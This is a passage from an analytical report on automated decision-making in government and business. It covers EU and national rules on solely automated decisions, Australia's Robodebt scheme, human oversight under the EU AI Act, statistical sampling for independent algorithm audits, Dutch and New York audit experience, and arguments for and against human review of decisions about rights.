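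The Council of the EU's draft negotiating mandate of June 2026, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), contains a longer version of this recital. Under it, a company may automate a decision that a person could make, but if several automated methods are equally effective, it should use the least intrusive. A lender would have to consider whether its software could work with less data, but not whether a loan officer would be less intrusive. The draft therefore keeps the prohibition in form but gives companies much of what the Commission wanted for contracts. It does not help public agencies that have no contract with the people they decide about.

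The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Article 22 applies as it stands until the two institutions adopt a common text.

### The discretion test

Several countries decide whether an agency may automate a decision based on how much judgement it requires. If the law leaves only one correct outcome once the facts are known, software can in principle find it. A person should decide if the law grants discretion, which is the legal freedom to choose between outcomes by weighing the circumstances of a case.

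Australia's Administrative Review Council, which advised the government on administrative law, gave an early official statement of this test in its 2004 report *Automated Assistance in Administrative Decision Making*. The report dealt with expert systems, which apply rules written by people. The council concluded that these systems should generally make decisions only where no discretion is involved, though they could help officials make discretionary decisions. It also wanted legislation to authorise any system that decides by itself.

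Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". In German law, discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met. A margin of assessment is freedom in judging whether they are met, as when examiners grade an oral examination and a court won't replace their judgement with its own. Separate rules for tax and social security allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case.

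German road traffic law expressly permits the registration authority to register cars automatically. The owner must prove their identity and show that the car has insurance and a valid inspection, among other things. Software can check each condition against a database, and if all of them are met, the authority must register the car.

The same law lets an authority order a car's owner to keep a logbook of who drives it if the police could not find out who was driving during a traffic offence. The regulation uses the word "may", so an official has to consider how serious the offence was, whether the order is proportionate, and how long it should last. Two officials could reasonably reach different answers, so section 35a bars software from making the decision, even if its decisions would usually match theirs.

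In 2019, a deputy parliamentary ombudsman in Finland found that the country's tax agency was making large numbers of automated decisions without a proper legal basis. Under rules in force since May 2023, a Finnish authority may automate a matter if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. For example, an official could judge whether illness excuses a student's slow progress, and software could then calculate and issue the grant. The software must follow rules that people have drawn up in advance, which excludes systems that learn their own rules from data.

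In June 2018, the French Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let public authorities base individual decisions on an algorithm alone, and upheld it on several conditions. Under one, an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. Under another, the authority must be able to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm treated their case.

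The ban on self-revision has a limited effect because developers can freeze a model after training or have someone approve each new version. The duty to explain is harder to meet. Testing a neural network on thousands of cases can validate it without showing why it refused a particular applicant. A French authority could therefore control every update to such a model and still be unable to use it as the sole basis for a decision.

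### Whether fixed rules remove discretion

An agency can make almost any decision pass the discretion test by replacing judgement with a fixed number. For example, a vehicle authority could program its computer to order that a logbook be kept for six months after every unsolved offence above a certain level of seriousness. No official would then make a choice in the individual case, but someone would already have chosen the level of seriousness and the six-month period.

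Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this shift in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples. Computer systems had replaced the officials who once met or wrote to people and judged their cases. The people who designed the systems and translated the law into code now made the choices.

There are good arguments for making these choices in advance. A fixed rule treats like cases alike, and an official can't bend it for a friend. If the agency publishes the rule, everyone can see it and argue about it, whereas even managers may not know how their officials usually decide. But a legislature often grants discretion because it can't foresee every case. Courts in Britain, Australia and other common-law countries prohibit officials from applying a policy so rigidly that they never consider an exception, which is how a computer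 applies it when there is no way for a case to reach an official.

It therefore matters who made the rule. If the legislature amends the law to prescribe a six-month logbook for certain offences, it has removed the discretion and must answer to voters for the harsh results. But if a programmer writes the same rule while the law still says "may", the agency has used its discretion once for everybody and hidden the choice in the software. A legislature can also add discretion. When Australia required officials to consider job seekers' circumstances before cancelling their payments, the existing software became unlawful although its code had not changed.

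The ICO's distinction between making a decision and applying a preset rule runs into a similar problem with private companies. The ICO says, for example, that a platform makes a decision when it analyses a tenant's letting history, landlords' ratings and payment behaviour to determine who may rent. If the platform instead used a fixed rule to reject anyone with two late payments, it would be less clear whether the software still made a decision. The rule would be simple and set by a person, but the tenant would still lose the flat because of an evaluation of their record.

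Establishing the facts can also require judgement. A law may grant a benefit to anyone who lives alone, with no discretion, but someone has to decide whether a claimant whose partner stays four nights a week lives alone. Software can apply such a rule only after a person has decided this or a designer has chosen a proxy, such as whether two people share a postal address.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme substituted average earnings for actual fortnightly earnings. The law required people on income support to report their earnings every fortnight, and their entitlement for each fortnight depended on what they had earned in it. The tax office held figures for longer periods, often a whole year. If its figure differed from the reported earnings and the person did not provide payslips or other proof, the system spread the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights and calculated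 a debt from the average.

Suppose, to simplify, that the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight, minus half of any earnings above 100 dollars. A woman has no work for 13 fortnights and correctly receives 500 dollars in each. She then finds a job, leaves the benefit, and earns 2,000 dollars in each of the remaining 13 fortnights. She earns 26,000 dollars for the year, an average of 1,000 dollars a fortnight.

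The system assumes that she earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those when she had no work. On that assumption, her benefit should have been

500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 50 dollars

She appears to have received 450 dollars too much in each of 13 fortnights, so the government demands 5,850 dollars, although she owes nothing. The calculation would be right for someone with steady earnings, but many people on income support work irregular hours or for part of the year.

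Robodebt would have passed a simple version of the discretion test, because its calculation involved no discretion. Australian law also allowed computers to make social security decisions. But no law allowed the government to treat an average as proof of what a person had earned in a particular fortnight. Permission to automate a decision doesn't make the method lawful, and a human official who relied on the same average would also have acted unlawfully.

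Automation greatly increased the scale of the error. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year and often asked employers for the missing information. At its peak, the new system started about 20,000 cases a week and left recipients to find payslips that could be several years old. According to figures given to the Federal Court, the government unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and collected about 751 million from 381,000 of them.

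In July 2023 a Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Officials had also recognised that the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal to cabinet left this out. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and it left the scheme unchanged because each ruling bound it only in the individual case. It stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court.

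The requirement for a legal basis eventually let people undo some of the harm, though it did not prevent it. In 2020 the government agreed to refund what it had collected. A class action settlement approved in 2021 added 112 million dollars. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further 475 million dollars, subject to court approval, after the claimants sought to reopen the case using evidence from the Royal Commission.

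The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Agencies would have to explain in plain language when and how they use automation, offer a clear route to review, and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. If the Robodebt formula had been public, outside lawyers could have compared it with the Social Security Act before the first notice went out.

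### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, including many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. Software for detecting financial fraud is exempt from the credit-scoring category. A system intended only for a narrow procedural task can also be exempt from the high-risk classification, unless it profiles people.

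Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, decide in any particular situation to disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

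Article 14 obliges providers to make human intervention possible, but it does not require a person to approve each output. The measures only have to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a person who monitors thousands of decisions and can reverse any of them may satisfy it. The EU legislature set a stricter rule for one use. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate.

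These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The text cites delays in the standards and guidance that companies need to comply. The EU adopted the AI part of the Omnibus on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

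Compliance with Article 14 doesn't authorise anyone to automate a decision. An agency could install a stop button, train its overseers and let them reverse any refusal of a benefit, but have no one review most refusals before they take effect. Those refusals would be solely automated decisions, and they would breach Article 22 unless a law permitted them and protected the claimants.

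## Independent audit

A law can allow an agency to let software decide alone, but that doesn't show how often the software is wrong. If nobody reviews cases before the decisions take effect, an independent auditor has to establish that errors are rare and that people can get them corrected.

Auditors can find faults that case-by-case reviewers miss. An official who checks one file at a time can hardly notice that the software refuses one group more often than another, and rarely sees the code. Auditing also becomes more important as officials do less. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021), algorithms will have to meet stricter standards as staff become less involved in decisions about citizens and businesses.

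### What an auditor must establish

An audit can stand in for prior review only if it answers five questions:

- How often is the software wrong in real use? The auditor draws a random sample of actual decisions and has competent people decide the same cases without seeing the software's answer, so that automation bias can't influence them.
- Whom do the errors affect? The auditor compares error rates between groups, such as men and women or native and foreign-born applicants.
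- What does the software do with cases outside its intended range? These are rare in a random sample, so the auditor has to make some up, for example by leaving fields empty or entering contradictory data.
- Can people get errors corrected? The auditor can submit test complaints, follow real ones, and record how long they take and how many succeed.
- Can the organisation reconstruct an old case? The auditor picks past decisions, asks for the data and the version of the software used, and runs them again.

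Dutch passport offices keep some of the records needed to reconstruct a decision. Their software advises officials on whether a photograph meets the technical requirements. According to the government's answers to parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), the offices record which version of the software an official used. If the official accepts a photograph against the software's advice, the office keeps the photograph and the official's reason for 16 years.

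The first two questions are hard to answer when nobody knows the right outcome, as with rejected loan applicants, or when it becomes known late. A bank may not hear about a fraudulent payment for months. An auditor can then measure only some of the errors and has to state which ones are missing.

### Process, software and outcomes

In a process audit, the auditor examines how an organisation manages the system, including who is responsible for it, who can change the code and whether anyone monitors the results. In a software audit, the auditor inspects and tests the code, the model and the data. In an outcome audit, the auditor examines the decisions that people received.

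An organisation can have good procedures and still run software that calculates the wrong answer. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) reported that swapped formulas meant one of the Dutch probation service's algorithms had never accurately predicted the risk of reoffending. The inspectors calculated that the mistake had led to a wrong risk assessment in about a quarter of recommendations. NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) identifies the algorithm as OxRec and reports that the service uses it about 44,000 times a year to advise judges and prosecutors. People made the final decisions, but someone who recalculates many scores can find an error in the formula that a judge who receives one score can't detect.

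Correct code can process an income figure that is two years out of date, so testing the software isn't enough. An outcome audit can reveal the resulting errors, though not necessarily their cause.

The auditor also has to check decisions against the right requirements. Comparing Australia's Robodebt notices with the scheme's own formula would have revealed hardly any errors, because the computer calculated the averages as its designers intended. Only a comparison with the Social Security Act would have shown that the debts had no legal basis.

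### How many decisions to check

Suppose the software gets a share *p* of its decisions wrong. The chance that *n* randomly chosen decisions contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the auditor finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Finding no errors in a sample of 300 cases supports the conclusion that the error rate is below about 1%, and finding none in 3,000 supports a bound of about 0.1%. Auditors who always use this method will set the bound too low in at most 5% of their audits.

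The sample size an audit needs depends on the error rate the auditor wants to rule out and hardly at all on how many decisions the system makes. If a person takes 20 minutes to decide a case again, auditing 3,000 cases takes 1,000 hours, while reviewing a million cases before the decisions take effect would take more than 330,000 hours.

Finding even one error raises the bound considerably.

| Errors found | Upper bound with 300 cases | Cases needed to support a rate below 1% |
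|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

The auditor must fix the sample size in advance. An auditor who finds an error among 299 cases and keeps adding cases until the figures look good enough will pass bad systems more than 5% of the time. The bound also assumes that the people who re-decide the cases recognise every error. If they recognise only half, 300 cases with no detected errors support only the claim that the error rate is below about 2%.

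A good overall result can hide a bad one for a small group. Suppose 5% of applicants were born abroad, and the software is wrong in 10% of their cases but never wrong about anyone else. Its overall error rate is then 0.5%, and a random sample of 300 applicants has a 22% chance of containing no errors. Only about 15 people in that sample would be foreign-born, and 15 correct decisions would support only the conclusion that the error rate for foreign-born applicants is below 18%.

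The auditor therefore needs a separate sample of about 300 cases from this group to support a claim that its rate is below 1%. If the auditor calculates a 95% bound for each of ten groups, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach 40%. To be 95% confident about all ten at once, the auditor needs roughly 530 clean cases from each.

### When a result expires

An error bound applies to the decisions from which the auditor drew the sample. It is weak evidence about later decisions if a supplier updates the model, a new group of people starts to apply or the law changes. The Netherlands Court of Audit asks agencies whether they update their models in line with current law, since a model built on last year's income limits can refuse people who qualify under this year's.

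A fixed expiry date for an audit is simple to enforce. New York City, for example, requires a new bias audit of a hiring tool every year. But a year is too long for a system that its supplier updates every month, and may be needlessly short for one that applies fixed rules under a law that hasn't changed. It is safer to set an expiry date and also require a new test after any change that could affect the results.

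Organisations don't always know when their cases change, so they also need to keep sampling decisions between audits. If an agency checks 25 random decisions a month and the error rate rises to 5%, the first sample after the increase has a 72% chance of containing an error. Finding one could alert the agency long before the next annual audit, although 25 cases are too few to show how large the problem is.

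### Who counts as independent

An auditor can be independent of a system's developers but still depend on the company that uses the system. A company that chooses its own auditor can avoid strict ones, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The company may also decide which records the auditor sees. In Utah's prescription pilot, the doctors who reviewed the AI system's decisions worked for the company that made it.

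Functional safety standards require assessors to be more independent when more is at stake. Under IEC 61508, an independent person can assess a function at safety integrity level 1, but level 4 requires an independent organisation. At the levels in between, whether the assessor must be a person, a department or an organisation depends on factors such as how novel and complex the design is. By the same principle, another department could audit software that issues parking permits, but software that refuses disability benefits would need an outside auditor.

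The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) has an unusually strong position because it is a public body that chooses what it examines. For its audit *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), agencies gave it access to their models, and it could explain in outline how they worked. The exception was the passport photograph software, which an outside supplier had developed and maintained. The contract contained no clear agreements about the algorithm, so the responsible agency could not check whether the algorithm still worked as intended. An agency that buys software therefore has to secure access for auditors before it signs the contract.

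Relying on private auditors also raises the question of who may call themselves an auditor. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would make auditors easier to identify, but enrolling would not test their competence, and a company could still choose and pay an auditor from the list.

### Nine algorithms in the Netherlands

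The Court examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using in 2022. It looked for systems with a large effect on people or businesses and a high risk of misuse, so its results do not describe government algorithms in general. Seven were technically simple, such as decision trees and programs that match records. Of the other two, one checked passport photographs and one predicted where crime would occur.

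The auditors asked each organisation to explain how it limited the risks in the Court's framework and to provide supporting documents. At least two auditors rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. The organisation could comment and send more evidence before the Court finalised the ratings. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any important point. This was mainly a process audit, since the auditors worked from documents and interviews and did not re-decide a sample of cases.

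Three of the nine algorithms passed the audit and six failed. Four of the nine could approve an application without an official, and they handled rent allowance, state pensions, pandemic support for businesses and medical fitness to drive. If an application did not meet all the conditions, it went to an official. Of these four, only the fitness-to-drive system passed. The other three failed mainly because the agencies could not show that only authorized employees could access or change the algorithm.

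The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) reports that it could not tell whether the decisions were correct. Most of the organisations did not check for bias, so the Court could not rule out that some algorithms disadvantaged certain groups. Many organisations took the absence of error messages as proof that a system worked, without comparing the number of cases that went in with the number that came out. The agency that ran the pandemic support scheme had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received, so nobody could say whether it had been right to grant or refuse the applications.

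Passing the audit didn't establish that an algorithm's results were accurate. One of the three algorithms that passed alerts municipalities when a person's social assistance may be incorrect. In October 2022, the government told parliament that it had no figures on how often municipalities followed up these alerts or how often the alerts were correct, according to the Tweede Kamer. It also said that periodic samples of the fitness-to-drive decisions had revealed no flaws, but it didn't give the sample size. Finding no flaws in 30 cases would suggest only that the error rate was below about 10%, while finding none in 3,000 would be strong evidence that errors were rare.

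### What happened after the Dutch audit

The responsible state secretary left the six failed algorithms running. Although an independent body had found the faults, she asked the ministries to have their own information and privacy officers judge whether it was responsible to keep using the algorithms while the organisations fixed the problems. The officers' answers satisfied her that the risks were under control for the time being.

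The benefits service had stopped using a risk model in 2020, after the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory. The model had picked out the applications most likely to contain errors, and without it the service needed more people to check them. An agency that expects to need more staff may be reluctant to act on an audit that finds problems with its model.

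The police and the migration department disputed some of the findings. The government pointed out that the Court had rated 23 of the police's safeguards for the crime prediction system as effective. It said that most of the others existed but the police had not documented them well enough. The migration department could not see how a simple search tool could be high-risk or biased. Testing the outcomes might have settled such disputes, because missing paperwork can mean either that a safeguard is missing or that nobody wrote it down.

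The police stopped using the crime prediction system in December 2025, more than three years after it failed the audit. The Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* attributes this to a police evaluation and does not mention the Court, so it is unclear whether the audit contributed.

The Netherlands Court of Audit has continued to audit algorithms, but only a few at a time. In February 2025, the *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025) reported that the Court was examining three in its annual audit, as in previous years. The Court's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) had counted 433 AI systems, in use or previously used, at 70 organisations. At three a year, the Court would need more than 140 years to examine them all once.

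Many of these systems were still experiments and may never need a full audit. But the Court can't rely on the organisations to identify the important ones, because it found that they had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

In 2026 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) published an audit of iTrechter, which the police use to search data from sensors such as number-plate cameras for signs of crime. Officers decide whether to follow up the vehicles it flags. The Court's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them at least partly. A public prosecutor must approve each search profile before the police use it, and they may use it for no longer than a year.

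However, they had not done the data protection assessment required by law. They also did not record what happened after a vehicle was flagged for the motorway team that the Court studied, so nobody could tell how many flagged vehicles officers had followed up or how often this had led to anything. As in 2022, the Court could judge the organisation's safeguards better than the results of its algorithm.

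### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to select people for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool. The employer can choose and pay the auditor, who must not have helped to develop or use the tool.

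The audit measures outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer may publish this result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The auditor may also leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though a separate sample would be most useful for groups this small.

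An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups, not how often it makes mistakes. A tool that selects men and women at random would have a ratio close to 1, but it would often reject the best candidates. Similarly, a ratio of 0.6 doesn't show which of the rejected women should have been selected. The audit can therefore reveal an unequal result without showing that the tool chooses well enough to work without human review.

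Few employers seem to have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students examine the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because an employer without a published audit might not use such a tool or might have decided that its tool fell outside the legal definition.

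The city did little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". His team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Nobody had yet proved these breaches, but the difference casts doubt on the department's checks.

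The department had particular trouble detecting breaches by employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a Comptroller's newsletter republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Job applicants often didn't know that software had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. The Comptroller also criticised how the department handled complaints and reviewed bias audits. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of his recommendations.

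The Dutch auditors were independent and looked closely at how agencies ran their systems, but they had little information about outcomes. New York employers have to publish figures on outcomes, but they can choose the auditor, and many could ignore the law without the city noticing. Neither arrangement requires an organisation to stop using a system that performs badly. An audit can justify exempting a system from prior review only if the exemption ends when the system fails.

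### When the average is good but the decision is wrong

The main objection to replacing human review with audits is that a system can pass an audit and still wrong an individual. The Dutch benefits service pays allowances to 5.7 million households a year. If its software made one decision for each household and got 0.1% of them wrong, 5,700 households would receive the wrong decision. The software's accuracy in other cases doesn't help a family that wrongly loses its rent allowance. The agency also can't answer the family's complaint by citing the audit, because the audit doesn't show whether that particular decision was correct.

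Defenders of audits can reply that prior review wouldn't catch all these errors either, and that later review exists to correct individual cases. A person who appeals can report a fact that the software had no field for, such as an amputation. An auditor can find errors that nobody appeals, such as overpayments or the rejection of job applicants who don't know software screened them. Appeals are a poor guide to the overall error rate because they depend on who knows about the decision and has the time and confidence to challenge it.

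This reply is convincing only if people can and do use later review. If one in ten of the 5,700 households appealed and won, 5,130 would still have the wrong decision. A successful appeal may also come too late to prevent an eviction. Audits are therefore a better substitute for prior review when errors are easy to reverse than when they do lasting harm before they are corrected.

Auditors can help more people by using successful appeals as leads. If a tribunal finds a benefit calculation unlawful, auditors can search for every other decision that used it. The Australian government did not do this after the 2017 tribunal ruling against Robodebt.

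## Human review of decisions about rights

Even narrow, lawful and audited software will wrongly refuse some people, who still have a legal claim to what they were refused. Supporters of the fourth criterion therefore want people to keep reviewing decisions about rights even when the software meets the other three. They still have to specify which decisions count as decisions about rights, and whether the review must happen before a decision takes effect.

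### Where the boundary lies

A visa refusal easily fits the definition of a rights determination, because it either denies the applicant a legal entitlement or can affect them as seriously as if it did. Close relatives of citizens, for example, often have a right to a visa if they meet the conditions. Other applicants depend on an official's discretion, but a refusal can still separate a couple or cause someone to lose a job.

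Parking fines are a reason not to demand the same kind of review for every decision about rights. A fine determines rights because it creates a legal debt, but the amount is small, and a driver who pays and later wins a challenge gets the money back. A camera can time how long a car stayed, so an official who checked every fine before it was issued would mostly confirm the times.

When a payment is late but hasn't been refused, the person has no decision to challenge. A pension that arrives two days late may do no harm, but a tenant whose housing benefit is a month late may face eviction. An agency can deal with this by setting a limit, such as five days, on how long its software can hold a payment. After that, the agency could treat the delay as a refusal and have an official look at the case.

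A lowered search ranking usually falls outside the definition, because a business has no legal entitlement to a place in the results. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a law on automated decisions, excludes search and content moderation. But a guesthouse that gets nearly all its bookings through one website could go bankrupt after dropping to the fifth page, which is as serious as losing a licence. The same law does cover software that ranks job applicants, so whether a ranking is covered depends on what people use it for.

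Laws also differ on whether they cover favourable decisions. The general rule in the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* covers any decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, so both automatic loan approvals and automatic refusals need safeguards. The Act's rule for the police and other law enforcement bodies covers only decisions with adverse effects.

### A hearing, reasons and a judge who could be judged

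Sufficiently accurate software would remove the need for human review to catch errors, but some arguments for review would apply even to software that never made a mistake.

One argument for human review concerns the right to a hearing. An authority that takes away something a person is entitled to should let them answer the case against them, and their answer must be able to change the result. Software responds only to the kinds of fact that its designers anticipated, so someone with an unforeseen circumstance needs a person to listen. This last step is weaker now that a language model can accept an explanation in the claimant's own words. But accepting the explanation is of no use unless the system is also allowed to depart from its rule, and few agencies would allow a language model to do that. The argument also doesn't show that the hearing must come before the decision.

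The argument from reasons is that people can't contest a decision unless they are told the real reason it went against them, in enough detail to dispute it. Many neural networks can't give such a reason, but the argument applies only to opaque software. A program that checks written conditions can report exactly which one the claimant failed, whereas an official may give a respectable reason that hides a prejudice.

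Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, offer an argument that would exclude even transparent software. It can be set out in three steps:

1. In a democracy, people who judge others should themselves be liable to face the same kind of judgment.
2. A machine can't be put on trial, lose a home or go to prison, so it can never face the judgments it makes.
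3. Some judgments should therefore stay with people, however good machines become.

They call the property in the first step role-reversibility. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who could one day be the defendant has reason to think "there but for the grace of God go I", and the verdict is then a form of self-government. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors and judges when it has robot defendants. They concede that role-reversibility is not why juries were created, but consider it one of the best reasons for keeping them.

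The first premise is open to dispute. Role-reversibility may be valuable only because it makes judges careful and restrained, and then an equally careful and restrained machine would do as well. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson reject this because they see role-reversibility as a matter of duty, which holds even if machines produce better results in every other respect. The premise also fits jurors better than officials. A visa officer will never need a visa for their own country, and a well-paid civil servant is unlikely to claim income support, but hardly anyone thinks they should be barred from deciding these cases.

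Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) later connected the idea to mercy in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*. They argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody can automate mercy, even in principle. A programmer could reduce the penalty for everyone with a sick child, but those parents would then have a right to the reduction, so granting it would no longer be mercy. This is a strong argument about criminal sentences, where judges have room to be merciful. It has little force for pension calculations, because the law does not let officials increase a pension out of sympathy.

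### Huq's case for a well-calibrated machine

The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that any such argument supports a general right to a human decision. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he examined the possible justifications and found each inadequate: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the complaint that machines treat people as members of groups, and harm to others.

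Each argument for a right to human review is open to objection. The argument from accuracy works only where people are more accurate than the software. Officials often decide from paperwork and send out standard reasons, so a human decision doesn't guarantee that the person affected can take part or get an explanation. Officials, too, judge people by categories such as age or past record. And if automated decisions harm society, a government can regulate the systems without giving each person a right to human review.

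Huq would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he explains that this is a right to be treated by a sound instrument more than a right to a correct result. He also warns that individual appeals can increase errors. His example is a school system in which the wealthy parents of students with deservedly low grades are the most likely to complain and to persuade fallible reviewers to raise those grades.

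For example, suppose software grades 1,000 students and gives 40 of them a grade that is too low. A hundred students appeal, but only ten of them are among the 40. The reviewers correct eight of those ten grades and wrongly raise 18 of the other 90, so the number of wrong grades rises from 40 to 50. If reviewers make mistakes at these rates, appeals reduce the number of wrong grades only when more than a fifth of the students who appeal have a wrong grade.

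Huq's proposal suits predictions better than decisions about entitlements. Nobody can know today whether a prisoner will reoffend, so the most the prisoner can ask is that the prediction come from a sound method. But a payslip can show whether a claimant earned less than the income limit last month. If it shows that she qualifies, the software's good record in other cases is no reason to refuse her.

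The right would also be hard for one person to enforce. No one can prove from a single refusal that the software is badly calibrated, and getting the agency's data on thousands of other cases would require a court order or an independent audit.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) reject the argument that decisions should be automated because human judgement is flawed. They say that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms can't yet handle and may never be able to. Software also gives more weight to facts that are easy to express as numbers, which can change what the decision is about. For example, the question of whether a parent is coping might become a count of missed appointments. However, Solove and Matsumi accept that people often review an algorithm's output badly, as Green also found. Their objection therefore supports keeping some decisions away from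 software more than it supports adding a reviewer.

### Before or after the decision

Long before agencies automated decisions about benefits, the US Supreme Court ruled on whether people must get a hearing before their payments stop. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, because people without other income can't support themselves while they wait. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold a full hearing afterwards.

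In the second case the Court weighed what the person stood to lose, how much an earlier hearing would reduce the risk of error, and what that hearing would cost the government. Eligibility for disability benefits did not depend on poverty, and written medical reports settled most cases, so the Court thought an earlier hearing would add too little. These considerations closely match *c*, *s* and *r* in the cost formula for prior review. They favour prior review when a claimant would go hungry and later review when a refund would repair nearly all the damage.

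An organisation can also review only some decisions in advance. Medicare Advantage, in which the US government pays private insurers to cover older and disabled people, gives a rough idea of the workload. The insurers require doctors to get approval before providing certain treatments, and patients or doctors can appeal a denial. The health policy organisation KFF counted 52.8 million decisions on these requests for approval in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

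| Arrangement | Human reviews at 2024 volumes | Errors it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Prior review of every decision | 52.8 million | None, if reviewers are perfect |
| Prior review of denials only | 4.1 million | Wrongful approvals |
| Later review on request | About 470,000 | Wrongful approvals, and wrongful denials that nobody appeals |

Reviewing only denials in advance would take less than a tenth of the work of reviewing every decision. Waiting for appeals would cut the remaining work by almost nine-tenths, but it would leave millions of denials unexamined. The figures don't show how many denials involved software, but they are useful evidence of what people do when an organisation turns them down.

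### How many people appeal, and how many win

In 2024, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials. Insurers reversed 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered, at least in part, so appeals changed only about 9% of all denials.

Nobody knows how many of the other 3.6 million denials were wrong. If patients had appealed those too and won 80.7% of the time, another 2.9 million denials would have been overturned. That estimate is probably too high, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A reversal also doesn't prove that the insurer made a mistake. As KFF points out, the doctor may have left a document out of the original request and supplied it on appeal. In that case, the denial was correct on the information available, though the patient still had to wait.

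Appeal rates ranged from 1.6% of denials at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. The insurers cover different treatments and patients, so the gap doesn't prove that Kaiser's patients found it harder to appeal. But a low number of complaints alone doesn't show that an organisation's decisions are sound.

Who hears the appeal may matter as well. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers decisions made in 2025 by the largest insurers in three programmes. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. The reversal rate was 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the insurance marketplace set up by the Affordable Care Act. (Because the sample differs, the 67% doesn't show that reversals have become less common since 2024.)

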